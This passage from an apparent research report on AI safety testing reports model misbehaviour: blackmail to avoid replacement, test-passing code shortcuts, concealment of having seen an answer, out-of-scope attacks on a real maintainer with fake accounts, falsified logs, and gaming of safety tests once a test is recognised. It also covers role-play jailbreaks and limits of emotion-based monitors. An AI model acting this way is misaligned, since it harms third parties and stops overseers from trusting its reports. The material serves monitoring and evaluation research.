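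Smaller models did worse. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, and the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models added random noise to their weights. The 9-billion-parameter model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero.

Each of the eight sessions started from the original weights, so a better edit replaced the previous one instead of building on it. The series therefore does not show that improvements accumulate, although Fan and colleagues present it as steady improvement. How widely an edit applies matters more for testing, because a model with the best edit forgets faster in every conversation, including those unrelated to mathematics. Higher scores on mathematics problems do not show whether the model still follows an early safety instruction after a long exchange.

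### Testing what an update does

Researchers often judge updates made while a model runs by whether the model then predicts nearby text better. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perplexity*, argue that this is weak evidence that the model has learned something it will use later. In their framework, testers remove the original text and check whether the model recalls a fact when asked directly, in different words and after a delay, and whether a correction replaces the old fact. They also check whether unrelated behaviour stays the same (locality), and compare the update with simply saving the text and looking it up.

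Song and colleagues tried this on three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights. They invented access codes, gave each model a sentence containing a code, and made one small update to a set of extra weights. The models then assigned a higher probability to the right code, but none produced it in answer to any of its 48 questions. The models always wrote the most probable token, so if the right answer rises from 1 to 2 per cent while a wrong one stays at 50, the prediction score improves but the response stays the same.

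A stronger update to the smallest model raised direct recall of the codes to 35 of 48 questions, or 72.9 per cent. But the model's pass rate on locality tests, which check whether unrelated behaviour stays the same, fell from 97.9 to 9.7 per cent.

Locality is probably the most important of these measures for oversight. An update that stores an access code could weaken an unrelated behavior, such as refusing dangerous requests, and a test of recall would not reveal this. The experiment used a simple update method on small models, and better methods may avoid this trade-off. Saving the text and looking it up worked in all 48 cases of an easy test, but when the researchers added decoys, the search did not rank the right passage first in any of 48 cases.

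### Checking that a reset works

Restoring the weights may not fully undo an update. *LARC* (2026) describes a reset that also restores the state of the random-number generator and clears the update algorithm's records and any cached results that depended on the changed weights. After this reset, a model given a real update makes the same predictions as one given a sham update. Testers could use the same comparison to check other systems.

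They would also need to know what the developer means by a reset. One experiment in *LARC* resets the fast weights but deliberately keeps a separate memory of past cases, so earlier experience can still affect the model's answers.

A copying error can be hard to spot when the old and new weights are nearly the same. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes an optional check in software for training language models. Before the first transfer of weights, the check fills the destination with random numbers. Any part the transfer misses still holds those numbers, so comparing the copy with the original easily reveals it. The check is meant for the start of training, but the same method could expose an incomplete reset.

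Servers that handle many users must also keep their memories separate, or one person's conversation could alter another person's answers. *RW-TTT* (2026) describes a system that gives each request's changeable state an owner and a version number. A change takes effect only after the system commits it, and the system can return to an earlier version.

Frequent resets make a system easier to test, but they remove useful learning. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) compares reset schedules for models that adapt continuously to new data. Average accuracy rose from 7.7 per cent with a reset interval of 1,000 to about 35 to 36 per cent with intervals of 10,000 to 50,000. A method that reset part of the model when it seemed close to collapse reached 38.3 per cent. Developers may therefore have a reason to let changes accumulate even when frequent resets would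 be safer.

### Whether safe behaviour survives

Most direct studies of how test-time updates affect safety examine deliberate attacks. For ordinary use, the closest evidence comes from fine-tuning, in which developers continue to train a finished model on new data. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites experiments on two older models, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, in which training on standard instruction data sharply reduced refusals of harmful prompts within five gradient steps. Because the loss was this fast and depended on the task, a small or harmless-looking update is not necessarily safe.

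*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports similar damage from only 100 harmless training examples. In one setting, the model complied with 83 per cent of the harmful requests in a standard test after training on randomly chosen examples. Training instead on examples whose effect on the weights conflicted least with safety training lowered the figure to 54 per cent. Compliance stayed above 52 per cent in every setting, so selecting examples this way did not prevent the damage.

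These results do not apply directly to Gated DeltaNet, because its layers change only their temporary memory as the model runs. Fine-tuning changes the trained weights, which hold most of what a model learned in safety training. The results are more relevant to systems that keep their updates, particularly if the updates change many weights at once.

A model's behaviour before an update may also reveal little about how it will respond to one. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026), researchers trained a version of Llama 3.2-3B to be fragile. Its safety scores fell substantially after a single update on ordinary instruction data and stayed low after hundreds more. The same happened with data that the researchers had not used to make it fragile. Because they created this weakness themselves, the experiment does not show how common it is. But the result is another reason to retest a self-updating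 model after typical updates.

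## Emotion-like internal states in language models

A language model can acquire something like a modulatory signal even if engineers never built in a component to produce one. During training, it learns internal patterns that shift its behaviour across many tasks. Some correspond to emotions such as desperation and calm, and others to character traits such as malice or a tendency to flatter.

### A direction that acts as a signal

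Let h be the list of numbers that represents a token inside a transformer. A direction is another list, v, of the same length. Multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the results gives the projection h·v, which measures how strongly h contains the pattern v. Researchers can also add the pattern to h themselves while the model runs, which they call steering:

h → h + c · v

The number c sets the strength of the steering. If a neuron in a later layer has input weights w, steering changes its total input by c × (w·v). Every later layer takes input from h, so adding one direction can affect thousands of neurons at once. The change is additive but, as in the Vecoven design, a large one can stop a neuron responding to other inputs. Steering also affects which earlier tokens the model attends to, because attention layers compute their queries and keys from h.

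In the general form from the start of the report, the signal m is the projection h·v, and the modulator g is the computation in earlier layers that produces it. The model computes m from the text so far, so the same text gives the same m, apart from rounding.

### Vectors for 171 emotion words

The main study of such directions is Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), which examined Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "afraid" and "brooding", and had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each emotion. They then fed the stories back through the model and recorded its internal activity.

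The average activity for one emotion, u, also contains patterns common to most text, such as grammar. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, reconstructed the method and describe how to remove them. They ran emotionally neutral texts through the model, found the main directions p₁, p₂ and so on along which its activity varied, and subtracted whatever part of u lay along them:

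v = u − Σ (u·p_k) p_k

If u were (3, 4) and the only neutral direction were (1, 0), the emotion vector would be (0, 4).

Anthropic found that, across a large collection of documents, each vector was most active on passages that clearly involved its emotion. In another test, a user reported taking a dose of Tylenol and asked for advice. Only the dose changed between prompts, and as it rose towards a life-threatening level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. The vectors also predicted which of 64 activities the model preferred, and steering with a pleasant emotion's vector while the model read an option made it choose that option more often.

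### Blackmail and cheating

To test whether the vectors influence harmful behaviour, the researchers used a fictional scenario in which the model works as a company's email assistant. It reads emails showing that the company is about to replace it and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early, unreleased snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22 per cent of runs across a set of such scenarios. The released model rarely does so.

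Steering toward "desperate" raised the blackmail rate, and steering toward "calm" lowered it. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports extremes of 72 per cent with more desperation and less calm, and zero with less desperation and more calm. Weakening "nervous" also increased blackmail, perhaps because it removed some hesitation.

"Anger" had a less regular effect. Moderate steering increased blackmail, but at high strength the model revealed the affair to the whole company and so could no longer use it as leverage. A tester who counted only blackmail could mistake the resulting drop for an improvement.

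The second set of experiments used programming tasks whose requirements the model could not meet honestly. In one, it had to sum a list of numbers in an impossibly short time. It found that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and used this to write a shortcut that passed the tests but failed on lists without the property. Without steering, "desperate" rose after each failed attempt, spiked when the model considered cheating and fell once the shortcut passed.

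Steering with "desperate" increased cheating across a range of similar tasks, and steering with "calm" reduced it. Weakening "calm" also increased cheating, with outbursts in capital letters and open remarks about cheating. Strengthening "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the model's written reasoning stayed composed and methodical, so someone reading it for signs of agitation would have found none.

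### The case for an early warning

Anthropic proposes measuring these vectors during training and use, so that a spike in desperation or panic could trigger closer checks of the model's behaviour. A single measurement might cover many kinds of misbehaviour, including some that nobody anticipated. The case in which the model cheated while its text seemed calm supports this proposal, since the cheating could not have been predicted from the text. But the researchers induced the desperation in that case, so it doesn't show whether the signal also rises before misbehaviour in ordinary runs.

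The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April 2026 report on the model's abilities and risks, reports that negative emotion vectors rose when the model repeatedly failed at a task, in some cases before it cheated. In one run, a software tool returned no output and the model made 847 attempts to get around the problem. The "frustrated" vector peaked early, while the "desperate" vector rose gradually.

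However, desperation is not a reliable sign of every kind of misbehaviour. The same system card examines destructive actions, such as deleting files without being asked. The researchers took real transcripts, cut them off just before the destructive step and had an earlier version of the model continue them. Steering with "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, while steering with frustration or paranoia made them rarer. In transcripts without steering, positive emotions were also more active before destructive actions than before harmless pauses for thought.

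The negative vectors probably made the model stop and think, which usually reduced the risk. An alarm for desperation would probably not have gone off before these actions. Steering the model towards calm helped in the blackmail scenario, but it might have made these actions more likely.

False alarms are also a problem, because the vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the passage the model is reading or writing. When the model writes a story, they follow the character's emotions and may return to the assistant's own when the story ends. In the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" vector first became more active when the model read the executive's desperate emails, before it had decided to do anything.

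### Emotions or situations

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) proposes that these findings instead reflect how the model represents its situation, for example as running out of options or being watched. People describe such situations in emotional language, so vectors made from emotional stories partly capture these representations. On this view, activation of the desperation vector falls when the model finds a shortcut because the model is no longer stuck, and steering works only to the extent that the emotion is a good proxy for the situation.

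This matters for monitoring because a dangerous situation may have no strong emotional counterpart. The system card describes two cases in which early versions of Mythos Preview concealed what they had done. In one, the model accidentally saw the answer to its task, used it, and widened its stated margin of error to avoid looking suspicious. Sparse autoencoders showed that features for strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active. Peiris notes that the card does not report the activity of the emotion vectors in either case and suggests measuring it. If it was flat while the concealment features were active, a monitor based on emotions would miss this kind of behaviour.

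The emotion vectors most similar to a feature for "unsafe and risky code" had a cosine similarity of 0.13 to it, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Squaring 0.13 gives about 0.017, so each of those vectors accounts for less than 2 per cent of the feature, though all 171 emotion vectors together could account for more.

Peiris argues that the situational account is simpler because it explains desperate cheating, cheerful destruction and strategic concealment with one mechanism. This argument is weaker than it seems, because almost any pattern of emotions can be matched to some description of a situation after the fact. Peiris also takes the model's composed tone while cheating as evidence that desperation was not the real cause, but an internal state can influence what a model does without affecting its tone. The proposed measurements would be more informative than either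 argument.

### How far this resembles neuromodulation

Emotion vectors resemble dopamine or serotonin mainly in their effect. One low-dimensional signal changes behaviour in many unrelated tasks, from choosing activities to writing code, while the connections stay the same. But no separate group of cells or subnetwork broadcasts the signal, and the model recomputes it at every token, whereas a neuromodulator can act for minutes after its release.

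Such a state can still last if the text keeps renewing it, as in the run with the broken tool. The model's own writing becomes part of its input, so an agitated passage could help sustain the agitation. Clearing the conversation would normally end the state.

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think the resemblance to emotion is too weak to justify Anthropic's term "functional emotions". They accept that the model interprets situations in a way that partly resembles human emotion. But fear also narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares a person to act. They see no comparable reorganisation in the model, whose computation has the same structure at every step. They add that brain activity for one emotion varies greatly between people and occasions, so a consistent "fear vector" looks more like knowledge of the concept of fear than like fear itself.

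The model's structure is fixed, but its attention is not, since anything that changes the hidden state h can change which tokens the model attends to. Researchers would need to measure whether desperation narrows that attention, as fear does in people. In the Mythos Preview experiments, emotion vectors changed how often the model deliberated before acting. This is some evidence of the kind that Goldenberg and Gross ask for, because it shows a change in how the model reached a decision, though not necessarily a lasting one. *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, a summary by Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, calls it debatable whether such findings can teach us anything about brains.

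### Tests outside Anthropic

Other researchers have reproduced the structure of the emotion vectors more convincingly than their effect on harmful behaviour. Van der Ben and colleagues extracted vectors for the same 171 words from two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. In each model, the main axis along which the vectors differed correlated with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. The correlations peaked at 0.76 and 0.83, close to the 0.81 reported for Claude.

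The second axis matched ratings of arousal, or intensity, less well. The correlation reached 0.45 with stories written by Gemma but only 0.21 with stories written by Apertus, so the result depends partly on the stories. The pleasantness axis was clearest in the first half of Gemma's network and then faded, whereas in Apertus it emerged only in the second half. A monitor built for one model would therefore need recalibrating for another.

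*Gemotions*, an informal replication, ran the blackmail test on the larger Gemma4-31B, with 100 trials per condition. It reports that the model chose blackmail in 86 per cent of trials without steering, 89 per cent with added desperation, 82 per cent with added calm and 91 per cent with calm removed. All three changes were in the expected direction. But even the largest gap, between 82 and 91 per cent, is not quite statistically significant by the usual standard, and the baseline of 86 per cent left little room for an increase.

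The effects are less orderly in still smaller models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering changed behaviour in models with 124 million to 3 billion weights, but also made Qwen models produce Chinese text and a Gemma model produce emojis. The vectors, or the disturbance they caused, evidently affected more than emotion.

In *Under Pressure*, Usman (2026) gave a Qwen model with 0.8 billion weights impossible programming tasks and varied the wording of a follow-up message. None of 20 answers showed signs of a shortcut after a calm message, compared with 11 of 20 after a message that pressured the model to pass the visible tests. That message also called a narrow shortcut acceptable, so the result may reflect permission more than emotion. Urgent wording changed the model's internal activity the most but produced signs of a shortcut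 in only three answers, so the size of an internal change was a poor guide to its effect.

Usman also steered two models with a vector for pressure and tested them on four questions. The vector made the 2-billion-parameter model more likely to choose a shortcut and the 0.8-billion-parameter model less likely. With so few questions, the reversal could be due to chance, but it is a reason to check what a vector does in each model before relying on it.

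### Character traits and drift

Anthropic had applied a similar method to character traits in 2025, when Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers prompt a model to show a trait, such as malice, and then to show its opposite. A second model discards responses that don't fit, and the persona vector is the difference between the first model's average activity in the two remaining sets. Researchers use these vectors to monitor and steer traits, and to detect changes in character caused by further training.

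Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors at many points in the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. These early vectors still shifted the finished assistant's behaviour, although the earliest ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to those from the end of pretraining. Safety training weakened the model's response to the malice and flattery vectors but did not remove it. The finished assistant may therefore contain the internal basis for modes of behaviour that it seldom shows.

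In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how models move between such modes during conversation. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the internal activity for each role. They then subtracted the average of the fully played roles from the activity of the ordinary assistant, which gave a direction they call the assistant axis. The projection of a model's activity onto this axis measures how close the model is to its default character. When they steered Qwen away from the assistant end, it often claimed to be a human with a birthplace and years of experience.

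Lu and colleagues measured drift by having other language models play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to their default character when helping with programming and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. A test set of programming questions would not have revealed this drift.

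The user's latest message predicted 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in a model's position on the axis, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that position depends mainly on the latest message, not the model's previous position. The evidence doesn't fully separate the two, because the latest message also carries information about earlier ones. For example, a message about grief usually comes from a conversation that has been about grief for some time.

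Drift away from the assistant end makes harmful answers more likely. The researchers first had a model play a role and answer a harmless question, then asked it a harmful one. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance accounts for roughly 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Harmful answers were very rare at the assistant end.

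In one simulated conversation, a distressed user became attached to Llama, which drifted away from its default assistant character and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. A model can also move back towards that character. Qwen, playing a dealer in inside information, gave unethical advice until a series of ordinary how-to questions moved it back towards the assistant. It then refused a request for help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs.

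Lu and colleagues also found a way to limit drift, which they call activation capping. If v has length 1 and τ is the lowest projection they allow, the rule is

h → h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

With τ = 5, a projection of 3 rises to 5, while a projection of 7 stays as it is. This is gentler than locking z, as Vecoven and colleagues did, because the signal can still vary above the limit. In Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent on prompts that use role play to get round safety training, without lowering scores on four tests of ability. In the conversation about suicide, the capped model acknowledged the user's distress and suggested contact with other people. The three models studied are smaller than the leading commercial models, and real users may behave differently from simulated ones.

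### States that may never occur naturally

Steering shows that a direction can change behaviour, but not how often the model would enter the steered state by itself. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under realistic assumptions, almost certainly no prompt produces exactly the same internal state as steering. The number of possible prompts is finite, while internal states can vary continuously, so prompts reach only scattered points in the space of possible states.

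Requiring an exact match is very strict, since a state that differed by a billionth would count as unreachable even if it led to the same behaviour. The experiments are therefore more informative. Mishra and colleagues took steered states from three open models and tried to find prompts that would reproduce them. One method worked backwards from the state to the text, and another added many examples of the desired behaviour to the prompt. Neither came close to reproducing the states. A better search might, but a behaviour that appears under steering isn't necessarily one that users can trigger with a prompt.

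A model's natural states may also lie along curves, so steering in a straight line can move the model away from them. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tests this with questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. If a model arranges the days in a circle, a straight path from Monday to Thursday cuts through the inside of the circle, where there are no days. Steering along the curve gave outputs closer to the model's ordinary ones than steering in a straight line did.

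Researchers can at least check that an effect doesn't come merely from disturbing the model's internal activity. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) compares emotion vectors with random directions of the same size. In three models that process images, adding an emotion vector made the model more likely to name that emotion and, on average, less likely to name the others. This is evidence that the vectors have a specific effect on recognising emotions, but it doesn't show that they have one on misbehaviour.

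The evidence is strongest when steering and ordinary transcripts agree, as they did for destructive actions in Mythos Preview. Even then, the result may apply only to the version tested. Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed during the later stages of Mythos Preview's training, so the steering results from the early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 may not hold for the released model.

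## What tests can show when a system has several modes

Most safety tests work by sampling. Testers run a system many times, count the failures, and estimate how often it will fail in use. If the system has several modes, the estimate depends on how often each mode occurs and whether the tests reach it.

### The arithmetic of clean results

Suppose a system enters a harmful mode at random, in one of every 5,000 uses on average. One test misses the mode with probability 0.9998, so there is about an 82 per cent chance (0.9998^1000) that 1,000 independent tests all miss it. In a million uses, the mode would appear about 200 times.

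Testers don't know in advance how often a mode occurs, so they have to infer a limit on its rate from clean tests, in which the mode doesn't appear. If the mode occurs at rate p, the probability of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. This is the basis of the "rule of three", by which the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate after n clean tests is about 3/n. After 1,000 clean tests the bound is 0.3 per cent, or up to 3,000 occurrences in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in 5,000 takes 15,000 clean tests.

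The rule assumes that the tests are independent. If a mode lasts for a whole conversation, 1,000 questions spread over 20 conversations count as only 20 tests, and the bound is about 14 per cent. The rule also assumes that testers recognise the mode when it occurs. If they notice it only half the time, they need twice as many tests for the same bound.

Testers can sometimes forecast failures that are too rare to appear in their tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each query's elicitation probability, the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. This may be far too small to show up in a single response, but the highest value in a sample rises predictably with the number of queries. As a simplified example, suppose the highest probability is one in a million among 100 queries, one in 100,000 among 1,000 and one in 10,000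 among 10,000. If the trend continues, the query most likely to produce the behaviour among a million will do so about once in 100 attempts. Jones and colleagues could forecast behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

### When tests and use reach different modes

A system's overall failure rate is a weighted average over its modes:

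failure rate = Σ (share of uses in the mode) × (failure rate within the mode)

A mode may be active less often in tests than in real use, even if it causes failures at the same rate whenever it is active. Suppose a mode is active in 1 per cent of real conversations and causes a failure in 10 per cent of those. The failure rate in real use is then 0.1 per cent, or 1,000 failures in a million conversations. If the tests never activate the mode, they will never produce this failure, however many are run. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.003 per cent on the failure rate, which is less than a thirtieth of the true rate.

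The calculation is correct for the kind of conversation the testers sampled, but it doesn't apply to the conversations users actually have. Forecasts from elicitation probabilities have the same weakness, because they extrapolate from a sample of queries.

Testers can partly correct for this if they can read and set the modulatory signal. In the example, they would measure how often the mode is active in real use, then put the system into that mode and test it. Thirty such tests would have a 96 per cent chance of revealing at least one failure, compared with 3 per cent for 30 random conversations from real use.

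### Setting the signal directly

Testers who can set the signal can also run the same tests at a series of values, as Tsuda and colleagues did with their scaling factor. This takes little computation for one signal. Four signals at five levels each need 5⁴ = 625 settings, which is still manageable. Thirty-two signals need 5³², or about 2 × 10²². At a million settings a second, testing them all would take about 740 million years.

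Testers can run far fewer tests if they assume that failures depend on only one or two signals at a time. Each setting of 32 signals includes 496 pairs of values, and fifty well-chosen settings are enough to cover every combination of values for every pair. Software engineers use the same method to test programs with many options. It can miss a failure that occurs only when three signals take particular values together.

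Testers can also record the signals while the system is in use. If most of the variation in the signals lies along three directions, testers can try five levels of each, which takes 125 combinations. However, a rare mode may lie outside those directions because it contributes little to the recorded variation.

The levels do not have to be evenly spaced either. Suppose a system changes from one behaviour to another somewhere between signal values of 1 and 9. Testers can locate the change to within 0.01 in ten tests by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining interval, while an even sweep at 0.01 spacing would need about 800. This works only if there is a single transition. If the system switches to a harmful behaviour at 4 and back again at 5, tests at 1 and 9 would show the same behaviour, and testers would have no reason to look between them.

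Random sampling of settings avoids these assumptions but gives a weaker guarantee. If 3,000 tests at random settings find no harmful behaviour, testers can be 95 per cent confident that at most about 0.1 per cent of settings are harmful. With 32 signals, that could still be about 2 × 10¹⁹ settings, and the system may spend much of its time in a few of them. Engineers can reduce the problem by building in limits that keep the system's signals within the tested range, as activation capping does for a model's default character.

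A sweep can also raise false alarms by testing states that the system never enters. If two signals always rise and fall together in use, a grid with five levels of each has 25 settings, but only the five on the diagonal resemble real states. A failure with one signal high and the other low might never occur in practice. Steering is an extreme case, since Mishra and colleagues proved that prompts almost never reproduce a steered state exactly. Setting the signal for one mode while the memory still holds the contents of another can also create a combination that would not arise naturally.

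Testers should not dismiss such failures, because a new kind of user or task could put the system in a state it has not yet been in. They can compare each failing setting with the states recorded in real use. The failure is urgent if the setting is close to those states. If it is far from them, the failure is mainly a reason to set a limit or an alarm.

### The same input after different pasts

When a mode builds up from experience, testers can look for it by giving the model the same input after different histories. They need to run each pairing of input and history many times, because two runs can differ by chance. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request in 98 of 100 runs from a clean start but in only 80 of 100 runs after a long conversation. Chance would very rarely produce such a large gap, so something about the conversation probably makes the model less likely to refuse.

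Testers can then vary the conversation to find out what causes the effect. They might keep its length and change its subject, or keep its content and change the order. Adding more and more neutral text before the request would show how quickly the effect fades. If the system's memory carries over between conversations, testers also need to start from different saved memories.

Testers can't try every history. With 20 kinds of event, there are 3.2 million sequences of five events. A result that stays the same after ten different histories shows only that those ten made no difference.

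The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran history tests after a security incident in July 2026. AISI had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with a simulated target but had left the model connected to the internet. In the most serious case, the model sent malicious code to a real software maintainer who had nothing to do with the exercise, and it created fake accounts to push for the code to be accepted. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 runs included unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations. Even at that rate, a test of ten runs would have had about a 10 per cent chance of showing no such actions.

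In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation. During long tasks, software periodically replaces the older part of a model's working text with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and inserted up to 16 pieces of information, such as that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

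After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 per cent.

Here the danger was that the new information changed the model's answers but not its actions, so testers who only asked questions would have thought the problem was solved. Six of the seven models in this experiment, including some from OpenAI, often attacked when they would say, if asked, that the attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they lacked the information about training needed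 to check this.

The replays have some limits. Developers would normally put an instruction about scope in the main prompt, not in a summary, and the models sometimes recognised that they were in a simulation. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it did so too often.

### Inferring modes from behaviour alone

History tests require testers to guess which pasts might matter. Biologists have a way to infer an animal's internal states from a record of its behaviour, without measuring the states or knowing what causes them. The method uses a hidden Markov model, which assumes that the animal is always in one of a few unobserved states and has a fixed probability of moving from each state to any other. Each state has its own rule for turning a stimulus into a choice. For a choice between left and right, the rule in state s can be

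probability of choosing right = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w_s · stimulus + b_s)))

where w_s is the animal's sensitivity to the stimulus in that state and b_s is its bias towards the right. A computer estimates which state the animal was in at each moment, fits the rules to those estimates, and repeats the two steps until the results settle. Researchers choose the number of states by checking how well the model predicts behaviour that they held back.

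Suppose the stimulus is +1 on the right and −1 on the left. An attentive animal, with w = 4 and b = 0, chooses right 98 per cent of the time when the stimulus is on the right and 2 per cent when it is on the left. A biased animal, with w = 0.5 and b = 2, chooses right 92 per cent of the time when the stimulus is on the right and 82 per cent when it is on the left. The two states look almost the same when the stimulus is on the right, but when it is on the left, a single choice of "right" is about 45 times as likely from the biased animal.

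*Unsupervised identification of the internal states that shape natural behavior* (Calhoun, Pillow and Murthy, 2019) applied the method to male fruit flies, which adjust their courtship song to what the female is doing. It found three states, and the male responded to the same cues with different patterns of song in each. The analysis of behaviour also helped to identify a modulator. It showed that activating a pair of neurons switched the fly between states, whereas biologists had thought these neurons directly commanded singing.

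*Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making* (Ashwood et al., 2022) reports something similar in mice that indicated which side an image appeared on. In the model, the mice had one engaged state, in which they relied heavily on the image, and several biased states, in which they made most of their mistakes. The states typically lasted for tens to hundreds of trials, whereas researchers had often treated mistakes on easy trials as random lapses. An average error rate would hide this pattern, because a mouse that gets 20 per cent of trials wrong throughout has the same average as one that gets none wrong in half its trials and 40 per cent wrong in the other half.

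The method would suit AI agents that make long series of comparable decisions, such as whether to follow or bypass a restriction. The stimulus could be a set of numbers describing each situation, and the analyst would not need access to the agent's weights. The analyst could fit one model to records of both tests and real use, then estimate how much time the agent spends in each state in each setting. These estimates are needed to calculate the weighted average above.

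A model that infers states from records can't find a state that never occurs in them, and it may represent a gradual drift as a series of sudden switches. An inferred state may also reflect something in the task that the analyst didn't record. For example, if an agent bypasses restrictions more often on Fridays because harder tasks arrive then, the model could classify the effect of difficulty as an internal mode.

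### When the mode depends on being tested

Tests become much less informative if the mode depends on whether the system recognises a test. In the extreme case, every test puts the system in one mode and all real use puts it in another. The rule of three then bounds the failure rate only in the first mode, and running more tests gives no information about the second.

Language models represent the difference between tests and real use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. A probe built from a yes-or-no question about being in a test worked best, and the results suggest that models could easily recognise existing deception tests as artificial. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six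 models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. Given one prompt of each kind, a probe with that score would rank them correctly more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Steering along the probe's direction changed how often several of the models mentioned being tested, but the strength of the internal signal did not reliably predict a model's statements or behaviour.

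Such probes may detect that a prompt looks like a test without detecting whether the model has recognised it as one. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tried to separate the two. They trained a 27-billion-weight Qwen3.5 model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention testing in its reasoning. They used the sign to label each answer by whether the model had recognised a test.

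The researchers then tried to predict the sign before it appeared, using the model's internal activity. They used ten linear probes, 22 versions of a tool that translates internal activity into likely words, and a second model trained to answer questions about internal activity. None worked reliably. They built all these tools on the original Qwen model so that the tools would have no information about the sign's new meaning. Tools fitted to the altered model might do better.

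The altered model was also much better at recognising exams than safety tests. With no special instructions, it added the sign to 91 per cent of its answers on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and to none on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. When the prompt said that the conversation was an evaluation, it added the sign to 94 per cent of its HarmBench answers. A single measure of "evaluation awareness" can therefore hide large differences between kinds of test.

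What a model writes about being tested is an even less reliable guide. Donnelly and colleagues cite AISI's comparison of two Claude models. When AISI asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified tests in 12.5 per cent of cases and Opus 4.6 in 45.5 per cent. But Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested without being asked in 11.0 per cent of cases, and Opus 4.6 in only 2.3 per cent. Someone who read only the models' reasoning would have concluded that the newer model recognised fewer tests.

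A model can become more aware that it is being tested without anyone training it to. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), published on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examined a stage of training that aimed to improve the abilities of OpenAI's o3 model and did not train it on safety tests. When o3 was given separate safety tests, the share in which it wrote that it was probably being tested for safety rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent over this stage.

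One of those tests tempted the model to falsify a log. Between the end of this stage and the model's release, reasoning about graders or oversight in that test fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent, and falsification and other misconduct fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned not to write about being watched. In a sample of ChatGPT responses from real use, reviewers confirmed reasoning about graders or oversight in about 0.03 per cent.

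More recent models seem to recognise tests more often. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. Anthropic uses interpretability tools to judge whether awareness of a test influenced its model's choice. It found this influence in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). But Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

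Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested have had mixed results. In an Anthropic system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, suppressing one internal pattern associated with being tested moderately increased misconduct, while random patterns had much smaller effects. Donnelly and colleagues cite work in which adding or removing written remarks about testing hardly changed the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

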